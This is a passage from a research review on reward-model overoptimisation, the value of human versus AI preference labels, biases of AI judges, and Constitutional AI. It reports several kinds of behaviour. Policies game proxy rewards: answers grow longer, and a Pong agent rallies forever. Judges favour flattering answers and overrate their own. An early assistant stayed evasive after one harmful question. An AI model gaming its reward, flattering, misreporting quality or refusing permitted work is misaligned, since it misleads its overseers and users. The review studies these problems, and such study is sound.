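Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, only half of the predicted improvement would then be real, but the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing answers unlike those in the labelled data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. In other experiments they had seen optimised policies give very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

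With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold score, and larger proxies generally benefited more. The gold score did not peak earlier when the policy was enlarged from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, though two sizes are weak evidence.

The KL penalty, the standard defence against overoptimisation, did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

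DPO is also prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and its relatives, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a correction for length to the training objective did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

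All these curves describe the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels. In the terms of Wen and colleagues, they compare R-train with a stand-in for R-human, and they don't measure R\*. If the gold model gives high scores to tidy programs that ignore leap years, a policy that writes more of them will get a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their work. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and cautioned that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

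### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean formula for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a deliberately simple model. The model has a huge stock of possible answers, each with a true score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, so at p = 0.01 an answer is relevant to about one prompt in a hundred. The policy must choose among the relevant answers. When p is high, comparisons collected for one prompt are often useful for another.

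The developer has M comparisons, and the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point. The average improvement Δ in the true score then obeys

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof handles K and M separately. A starting policy that knows nothing about the true scores earns the average score, whatever it picks. To do better, a policy has to favour high-scoring answers, which moves it away from the starting policy. A standard inequality from information theory limits what a given amount of movement can achieve. For any positive number t,

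$$t\,\Delta \le K + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\sigma^2$$

Dividing by t and choosing the t that makes the right-hand side smallest gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

M comparisons include at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about the rest, so their expected score is average. Any gain has to come from answers that appear in a comparison and are relevant to the prompt. There are at most 2pM of these on average, and no policy can do better than pick the best of them. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which gives the limit in M. The extra 1 inside the logarithm accounts for the option of choosing an average answer.

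When p is 0.01, the gain is at most about 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and about 4.5σ with a million. Collecting a hundred times as many labels therefore raises the maximum gain by roughly a third, while at a dollar a label the cost rises from $10,000 to $1 million. Similarly, the tallest of 20,000 people is not much taller than the tallest of 200.

The limit applies to both reward models and DPO, because it holds however the policy uses the comparisons. It is also fairly tight. Aouad and colleagues describe a scheme that compares every pair in a set of √(2M) answers, and its gain comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit when M and K are large. At p = 0.01, their guarantee for this scheme applies only with at least 80,000 comparisons.

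They recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM), so a hundredfold increase in comparisons would justify only 4.6 extra nats of movement. The ceiling levels off but never falls, so the theory explains why extra optimisation stops helping but not how much harm it does. To measure that harm, developers still need curves like those of Gao and colleagues.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with each proxy, and recorded the highest gold score across all n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

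The √(log M) curve still fit well when noise reversed a third of the labels, though the fit fell somewhat, to between 94.7% and 96.3%. A plain log M curve fit almost as well in all cases, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. With noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies but could not distinguish the curves for the smallest. On either curve, each additional label is worth much less than the one before.

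Whether people's verdicts follow the same law is untested. Even the noisy labels came from a single underlying score, whereas human raters disagree about what makes an answer good. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged model rather than training a policy. In the four prompts they examined, the gold scores were not quite normally distributed, with a longer tail on the low side. The experiments also did not measure p, so nobody can yet use the formula to calculate the ceiling for a real dataset.

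### Correcting many predicted verdicts with a few real ones

A developer with thousands of AI labels and a few hundred human ones can get a better estimate than pooling them would give. Suppose the developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers, and an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. The sampling error is under one percentage point, but the 70% measures the judge's preference rather than people's. Having the judge label another million pairs would only make that measurement more precise.

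Write Z = 1 when a person picks the longer answer and Ẑ = 1 when the judge does. The judge's average equals the people's average plus a bias, and the bias is the average of Ẑ − Z. Nobody can observe that difference on pairs that only the judge has seen. But if people label a random sample of n pairs that the judge labels too, the developer can measure the bias there and subtract it from the average over the N pairs that have only AI labels:

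$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum \hat Z \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum (\hat Z - Z)$$

Suppose people label 500 pairs and disagree with the judge on 100 of them, or 20%. In 80 of those pairs the judge picked the longer answer and the person the shorter, and in 20 the reverse. The bias is 16 points minus 4, or 12, and the corrected figure is 58%. The agreement rate can't be used to detect this bias, because it would still be 80% if the 100 disagreements had split evenly and the bias were zero.

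The method is called prediction-powered inference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance of the estimate, which shows how much the AI labels contributed:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Z)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Z - Z)}{n} = \frac{0.21}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.1856}{500} \approx 0.00039$$

The 500 human labels alone have a variance of 0.2436/500, or about 0.00049. A developer would need about 620 human labels to reach a variance of 0.00039 without the judge, so adding the 10,000 AI labels reduced the variance about as much as adding 120 human labels would have.

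A tuned version of the correction is more precise. The plain correction gives the judge's verdicts full weight, which adds noise when the judge and people often differ. The tuned estimate is a weighted average of the corrected figure and the simple human average, with a weight that depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with people's. Here the best weight on the corrected figure is 0.61, and the result is as precise as an estimate from 750 human labels. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the judge also picks the longer answer in 70% of the 500 shared pairs.

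| Estimate | Result | 95% margin of error | Worth in human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 pairs | 70% | ±0.9 points, around the wrong figure | None without a correction |
| People alone, 500 pairs | 58% | ±4.3 points | 500 |
| Plain correction | 58% | ±3.9 points | 620 |
| Tuned correction | 58% | ±3.5 points | 750 |

At Lambert's prices, the AI labels would cost under $100 and replace 250 human labels that would cost $250 to $2,500 or more. The developer still has to collect the first 500 human labels, and these must come from a random sample of the same kind of pairs that the AI judges. If people label only the hardest cases, or pairs from an older model, the correction measures the wrong bias unless the developer reweights their labels.

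### When the judge is no better than the model

Adding AI labels improves the estimate only up to a limit. Dorner and colleagues proved that the tuned estimate has the lowest variance of any unbiased method that uses randomly sampled yes-or-no verdicts and does not model how they depend on the prompt. Even with unlimited AI labels, it is at most as precise as an estimate from 1/(1−ρ²) times as many human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In the example ρ² is 0.35, so a billion AI labels would make the 500 human labels equivalent to only 770, up from 750.

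The limit is tightest where developers most want help, in grading a new model that may be better than the judge. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge is also right about 900 of the 1,000 answers. The value of its verdicts depends on where its 100 mistakes fall:

| The judge's 100 mistakes | Most that 500 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| All wrong approvals, so it approves everything | 500 |
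| 50 wrong approvals and 50 wrong refusals | About 620 |
| All wrong refusals | 900 |

If the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the AI labels can at most double the value of the human ones.

Without any human labels, a judge weaker than the models it grades can rank them backwards. This happens because the judge marks correct answers as mistakes on the questions it gets wrong, and a better model gives more of those correct answers. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which scored 79% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, to grade the ten top models on that exam, the resulting ranking was badly out of order. GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. That level of agreement alone guarantees the correct order of two models only if their true scores are more than 30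 points apart.

In tests on both benchmarks, using a judge could reduce the number of human verdicts needed by less than a factor of two at most, and often by far less, except when the leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. The theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it grades, so it also applies to today's strongest models, although the models tested are now old.

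The way past this limit is to find tasks where judging is easier than doing. A program that handles dates may be hard to write correctly, but anyone can test it on 29 February. By an extension of the theorem, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of human verdicts needed by up to a factor of four. Specialised evaluators might reach that accuracy in fields with plenty of training data.

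Dorner and colleagues point out that their result applies to any biased evaluator, including badly instructed crowdworkers. If the target is the verdict people would reach after careful thought, a contractor's hurried verdict is also a proxy. Once models write better programs than contractors can check in a few minutes, the same limit applies to collecting more hurried verdicts.

### The same subtraction inside DPO

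Xia and colleagues carried the correction over from estimating a percentage to training a policy. Write ℓ for the penalty that DPO charges on each labelled pair. Their debiased version averages the penalty over the AI labels and subtracts the error measured on pairs that have both kinds of label:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum \ell(\hat Z) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum w\,\big[\ell(\hat Z) - \ell(Z)\big]$$

The bracket is zero when the judge and the person agree. Otherwise, the formula replaces the penalty based on the judge's choice with the one based on the person's. The weight w adjusts for human labels from a different source, such as an old public dataset. If the model that wrote the AI-labelled pairs is twice as likely as the older source to produce the first answer and three times as likely to produce the second, the pair gets a weight of six.

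Their theory bounds how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. The part of the bound due to human labels is proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is how often the judge and people disagree and n is the number of human labels. With 20% disagreement, this part is the same for 500 human labels as it would be for 2,500 if the judge disagreed with people every time. The bound contains unknown constants, so it shows how the error scales but not how many labels a project needs.

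In most of the experiments, Xia and colleagues made "AI" labels by randomly reversing 40% of the original preferences, then restored the originals on 20% of the pairs. They compared their method with ordinary DPO on this mixture and with DPO on fully correct labels. Another test used a 1.7-billion-parameter model as a real weak judge and a 30-billion-parameter model in place of the human. The figures are win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks.

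| Task | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on correct labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, with a real weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

In the last row, the weak judge agreed with the stronger model on 62% of pairs, close to the 60% that random reversal leaves intact, but the correction recovered much less than it did after random reversal. The comparison is rough because the two dialogue tests used different pairs of answers. Still, a real judge's mistakes follow patterns, such as favoring longer answers, and patterned mistakes are probably harder to learn from a small sample than random ones.

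A second method from the same paper drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. It had a smaller effect in a similar test on summaries, raising the win rate from 77.6% to 79.0%, compared with 84.3% for fully correct labels.

Models scored all these results, and in the weak-judge test the scorer was the same model that had supplied the "human" labels. The debiased DPO experiments also lack an obvious comparison with DPO on the 20% of correctly labelled pairs alone. They show that correcting the AI labels is better than using them uncorrected, but not whether using them at all is better than discarding them.

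### Why labels go out of date

A correction measured on last month's answers may not fit what the policy writes after another month of training. In an early example, a Pong player learned to rally forever without scoring. Its predictor had as many labels as those in the main Atari experiments, but they all came from the start of training.

In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues asked for labels less often as training went on. They collected about as many labels between steps 10 million and 20 million as between 20 million and 40 million. This helped the predictor learn early while keeping some labels for later behaviour. They also tried to make better use of labels by asking about clips on which several copies of the predictor made different predictions, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random.

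Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of fresh labels. If a developer splits training into k rounds and trains a new reward model on new labels before each one, the predicted gold score at distance d rises by βd log k. With four rounds, the gold score would peak at four times the distance, and the peak would be four times as high. At a fixed distance, the predicted gain grows without limit as k increases, but in the model of Aouad and colleagues it cannot exceed about 1.4σd, however fresh the labels are. Gao and colleagues themselves expected their formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

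Later experiments support the direction of the prediction. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained the reward model with fresh labels in successive rounds and found that overoptimisation tended to decrease as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. With some methods of initialising the policy for each round, however, the policy often failed to recover from overoptimisation in early rounds.

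Most developers still collected their preference data once, from a fixed policy, according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025). This approach may use more labels than necessary. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and the policy as labels arrived, and chose the comparisons that would be most informative for the reward model. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched conventional training on 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect a million labels used this way to match a billion used conventionally.

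The tenfold saving was measured, while the thousandfold one is a forecast. Both sound larger than the policy improvement they imply. Under the ceiling of Aouad and colleagues, again with p at 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons from 20,000 to 200,000 raises the possible gain by only about 18%, and increasing it from a million to a billion raises the gain by about 30%. When extra labels add so little, a method can save an enormous number of them by training a moderately better policy from the same labels.

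## Comparison studies: where predicted verdicts depart from human ones

To use the statistical formulas, researchers need to know how often a predictor disagrees with people. They measure this by having both judge the same outputs and comparing the verdicts, without training a policy on those verdicts.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three of its own reward models on pairs of answers that people had compared, none of which the models had seen in training. The models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, agreed with the human choice on 71.0%, 75.6% and 81.2% of pairs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as judges, agreed on 74.3% and 72.1%.

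Whether 81.2% is good depends on how often two people would agree about the same pairs. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, six people and an AI judge decided whether the same answers broke particular rules. The judge agreed with a person in 86.7% of comparisons, and two people agreed with each other in 88.9%. Chance alone would produce about 54% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement above chance as a share of the maximum possible above chance, was 0.71 between the judge and a person and 0.76 between two people.

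An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. An AI judge matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other only 58% of the time. With so few pairs, the judge's true figure could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. A judge can exceed the agreement rate between experts just by always choosing the report that most experts prefer. If 70% of experts favour the same report in each pair, two experts agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while such a judge agrees with an individual expert 70% of the time.

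### Scoring one answer or comparing two

Agreement also depends on how the developer asks for the verdict. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on about 1,000 pairs of answers from each of three datasets of human choices. In one condition, the model scored each answer, and it agreed with people if it gave their preferred answer the higher score. In the other, the model compared the two answers and picked one. The table gives agreement with people for three of the models, with scoring before the slash and comparing after it.

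| Judge | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.1% / 72.9% | 73.8% / 73.7% | 79.1% / 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.3% / 72.8% | 74.3% / 68.1% | 81.6% / 60.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 75.9% / 67.8% | 72.4% / 68.6% | 72.1% / 51.2% |

Every model did better when scoring answers than when comparing them, on every task with usable results, although people usually find comparing easier. He and colleagues averaged the comparisons over both orders of the answers, so a judge that always picked the first answer would get 50%. A similar position bias may partly explain GPT-4's poor result on harmlessness.

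### Pairs that differ in one feature

A high agreement rate can hide mistakes that are all of one kind. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test built from riddles from many cultures, AI judges agreed closely with people (kappa of about 0.8). But they rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that people had labelled simply correct. The judges also shared about two thirds of their errors, so a second judge would miss most of these wrong rejections. A few hundred human labels can correct an average for such errors, but they can't correct the verdict on a particular answer.

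*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for systematic errors using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, flattery or vagueness. Each feature was tested on 100 questions. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The two rewrites formed the pair, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. In one pair, exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" in the jargon version and keeps blood pressure healthy in the plain one.

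Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid online raters judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions were about language research. They compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases on average. The rate was lowest for structure, at 12.6%, because people also liked lists. For jargon and vagueness it was above 50%, which is worse than chance. The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. The AI judges chose the flattering answer in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it less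 often than people did.

Some of these human majorities were weak. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a two-to-one vote as 67% agreement, and the length pairs averaged 71.9%, so all three raters agreed on only about one pair in six. When people are almost indifferent, any predictor will often conflict with the majority. The difference in how often people and machines choose responses with a given feature is better evidence of misprediction, because a judge that chooses the flattering response four times out of five is wrong about people even if they are indifferent to flattery.

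### How a mild tendency becomes a strong rule

The reward models had learned from labels with much milder tendencies. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, raters had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. On the specially built pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices, but the change of sign matters more, because it means that people slightly disliked the features that the model tended to choose.

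Part of the exaggeration comes from turning a probability into a choice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 65.5% chance of winning corresponds to a score advantage of 0.64. A reward model that has perfectly learned people's preference for structure adds 0.64 to the score of any structured answer. Between two otherwise equal answers, it always scores the structured one higher, although people would choose that answer only about two times in three. The bonus for jargon is only 0.18, but it still puts an answer with jargon ahead of any answer without it that would otherwise lead by less than 0.18.

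Features also occur together in ordinary answers. A rater may choose an answer full of technical terms because it is more accurate, but the label does not record the reason, and a model can detect technical terms more easily than accuracy. When the researchers isolated jargon, people chose it in 20.9% of pairs, compared with 54.4% in the training data, but the reward models chose it in nearly half.

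To fix this, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, plus some ordinary pairs for structure and jargon. Average conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

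Most of the improvement was in vagueness, where conflict fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. Conflict fell by only 3.4 points for length, and rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. These last three changes are within the margin of error. Nobody judged the new pairs, so their labels are predictions that people would like a rejected answer even less once it had the feature. This is a poor prediction for lists, because people often like them.

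### Judges and their own answers

AI judges also tend to favour their own answers, but a strong model may rank its answer first because it is the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated bias from quality by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models from four developers answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. If the other seven models rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, that model's bias is two places.

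By this measure, all eight models overrated their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also put them first overall, so its bias was only 0.97. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of competing answers, but the other judges ranked them even lower.

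This study compares the judges only with each other because physicians had not finished their own review. Still, the eight judges cannot all have ranked their own answers correctly. Correct places would add up to 36 (1 through 8), but the places they gave their own answers add up to about 27.

The bias was slightly smaller when the researchers revealed the models' names, so hiding them is no defence. Removing the grading criteria did not reduce the bias either. A likely explanation is that a model writes answers to the same standards of style and evidence that it applies as a judge. It would then also favour related models, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that functioned like them.

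Some researchers think such studies overstate the bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may pick its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. The fair test checks whether it would pick a wrong answer from another model of similar ability just as readily. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead subtracts a trusted "gold" judgement of each answer's quality from the judge's score.

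In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges showed no significant self-preference after an adjustment for quality. But they were rating models' selections, which may carry less of a model's own style than written answers do. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias in graded answers, and it was stronger when the judge recognised the output as its own. The bias is probably real for written answers, but its size varies widely between judges.

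### Doctors and lawyers

Agreement with experts varies just as widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that reported simple agreement, which ranged from 66% to 96% with a median of 83%. The figure depends heavily on what counts as the experts' verdict. Matching at least one expert is easier when the experts disagree more. One judge did so in 83% of cases, but agreed with the majority in only 51%.

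*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians on real cases differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. In another study, the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining the judges into a jury helped little, as one would expect if they shared many errors. A judge that detects missing facts may still misjudge whether a treatment is appropriate, so developers need to check each criterion separately.

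In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), however, a jury of AI models matched the scores of expert physicians more closely than a second panel of people did. The second panel scored only 30 cases, while the jury scored 300.

In law, experts often disagree with each other. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) had three legal experts score 50 simulated mediations on several measures. For the parties' satisfaction, the experts' kappa with each other was only 0.34, and the models' kappa with the experts ranged from 0.23 to 0.36. For the risk of litigation, the experts' kappa was 0.61, and the models' kappa with them was about the same. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification* (2026) compared AI judges with one expert on 30 human rights cases. The AI judges reached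 fair agreement with the expert at best, and often disagreed with one another about the same document.

Many researchers do little to check their LLM judges. Of the 49 healthcare studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 13 used no human experts to check the judge and another 21 used at most four.

### When the raters disagree

Five people labelled each conversation turn in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. The AI judge was less accurate on the turns that divided people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports the same pattern and also finds that models disagree more with each other on texts that divide people. Ambiguous material therefore explains some of the gap between human and predicted verdicts, but not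 all of it. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers almost identically (average correlation 0.967), so any large departure by a judge was the judge's error.

A predictor that returns a single answer cannot distinguish a close call from a clear one. Suppose 55 of 100 people prefer answer A in one pair and 95 prefer it in another. "A" is the best single prediction both times, but 45 people disagree with it in the first pair and only five in the second. Asking a language model how divided people will be does not yet work well. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites tests on several tasks in which models generally predicted human disagreement poorly.

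Developers may also remove disagreement before training begins. For Skywork-Reward-V2, annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide on. Liu and colleagues found that mixing opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting. Models trained on the filtered data may be more reliable on clear cases, but they have had little training on close ones.

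Asking a model to play many people does not restore the variety of human answers. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gave Korean survey questions to 640 AI personas. On a question that allowed two choices, personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same two 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for real respondents matched in the same way.

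### Predicting what people would think with more time

Christiano's case for prediction depends on machines that can anticipate considered verdicts. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues made an early attempt to build them in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). Careful judgements take a long time, so the team hoped to use a few of them alongside many quick ones. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* compares this task to distillation, the step in Christiano's IDA in which a fast model learns to predict human judgements.

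Volunteers gave the probability that a statement was true and could revise it when given more time. Some statements called for rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. People answered these within 15 seconds, then had another minute, then another three. Other statements were claims by American politicians and journalists, which people could research online for up to eight minutes in total. The researchers collected about 25,000 judgements and tested how well algorithms predicted the final judgements. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

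| Prediction | Estimates | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm, with all the slow judgements in the training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best algorithm, with 97% of those slow judgements removed | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |

With only 3% of the slow judgements, the best algorithm kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing 50%. But slow judgements were only a little more accurate than quick ones, so this was an easy test. The best algorithms used other people's answers to the same question and ignored its wording, so they could not have handled a question that nobody had answered. As the last row shows, even the true answer was a poor prediction of people's judgements, because people were often unsure or wrong.

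Language models can at least process a new question, and deliberative polls offer a way to test them. *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains that these polls aim to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue. Organisers survey a representative group, provide balanced information and time for discussion, and then survey the group again.

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) built AI personas from the party, age, education and other attributes of 526 American voters in a 2019 poll. They questioned each persona before and after a balanced briefing. On five questions about the opposing party, the real voters' hostility fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Hostility rose by 0.50 points among GPT-5.1's personas and barely changed among DeepSeek V3's. Among personas from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B,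 it fell by 1.04 to 1.42 points, five to seven times as much as among the real voters.

The voters had also discussed the issues with each other, while the personas in the main test only read about them. But that difference cannot explain why the GPT-5.1 and Gemini personas softened by 0.75 points when the researchers replaced the briefing with articles on pasta, gardening and chess. That was over three times as much as the voters had softened after discussing politics.

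Jang and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, and also found large errors. They built agents from the records of 498 respondents in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. The agents did not reproduce the respondents' initial opinions or how those opinions later changed. In simulated debates on other policies, many agents changed sides, but for five of the six models, the groups' final opinions were nearly the same whether or not the agents could see each other's arguments.

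Results are more mixed for verdicts on a chatbot's answers, which may be easier to predict than political opinions. Liu and colleagues' annotators could verify their labels with search engines and AI tools, which brings the labels closer to considered verdicts. People without AI tools matched these labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones, while AI judges on their own matched 75% and 63%. Christiano had proposed a contest between an AI and a person deciding quickly, and the AI lost this rough version of it. A combination of AI judges, human curation and similar verified examples reached 93% and 84%.

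*What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared ratings of emotional support from chatbots. Two AI judges agreed with the average of two clinically trained experts at kappas of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the quality they were rating, while ordinary raters reached 0.41 to 0.53. For some tasks, then, a predicted verdict may be closer to an expert's than an ordinary user's verdict is.

### Fixed answers and optimised ones

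All these comparisons used fixed answers, and no policy had learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes. Even with fixed answers, changing the test can reverse the ranking of two predictors. An older Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters scores 94.3 on RewardBench, while the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 0.6 billion, scores 85.2. On a test of picking the best of several answers, the small model scores 68.8 and the large one 61.5.

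A bonus of 0.18 for jargon decides the verdict between two fixed answers only when their scores are otherwise close. A policy in training can gain the same bonus on every question by adding jargon to all its answers. Comparison studies can identify such a bonus, but measuring how much a policy will exploit it requires a training run.

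## Training experiments: models trained on human labels and on AI labels

Labels from an AI judge that disagrees with people on a quarter of pairs might still train a model that people like, because training uses thousands of labels and some of the errors cancel out. To test this, researchers train one model on human labels and another on AI labels for the same task, then have someone judge the results.

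### Constitutional AI

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had trained an early assistant on crowdworkers' choices of the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful answer in others. The crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and after one objectionable question the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why. They replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model that applied short written principles, which they called a constitution, and kept the human labels for helpfulness.

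The first stage uses self-critique. It starts from a model that human feedback has trained only to be helpful.

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke harm, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It recommends an app.
2. The researchers ask it to criticise its answer under a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. It writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
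3. They ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it now advises against hacking.
4. They repeat the critique and the rewriting, drawing a new principle each time, until they have four revisions.

This produced about 730,000 revised answers from 182,831 prompts, about 42,500 of which people had written. The researchers trained a new model to imitate these revisions and the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when asked to revise without a critique.

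In the second stage, the resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model compares them using a principle, such as which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities it assigns to each answer become the label. Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied 43% of the comparisons. They then used reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF.

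Keeping the judge's probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, it settled on one answer, so its probabilities came out near 0 or 1 even without rounding, and the trained model's answers became more extreme. The researchers corrected this by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% label corresponds to a score difference of only 0.4, compared with 4.6 for a 99% label.

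Crowdworkers then talked to 24 versions of the models and made about 18,400 choices between answers, which the researchers converted into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The models trained on AI harmlessness labels were significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels and only slightly less helpful, and they were almost never evasive.

But the experiment changed the standard for the labels as well as their source. The crowdworkers who tested the models were told that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained itself. The AI labels were also made with this aim. The people who supplied the human training labels had not been told this, and Bai and colleagues think those labels probably rewarded evasion. New human labels collected under the new instructions might have worked as well as the AI labels.

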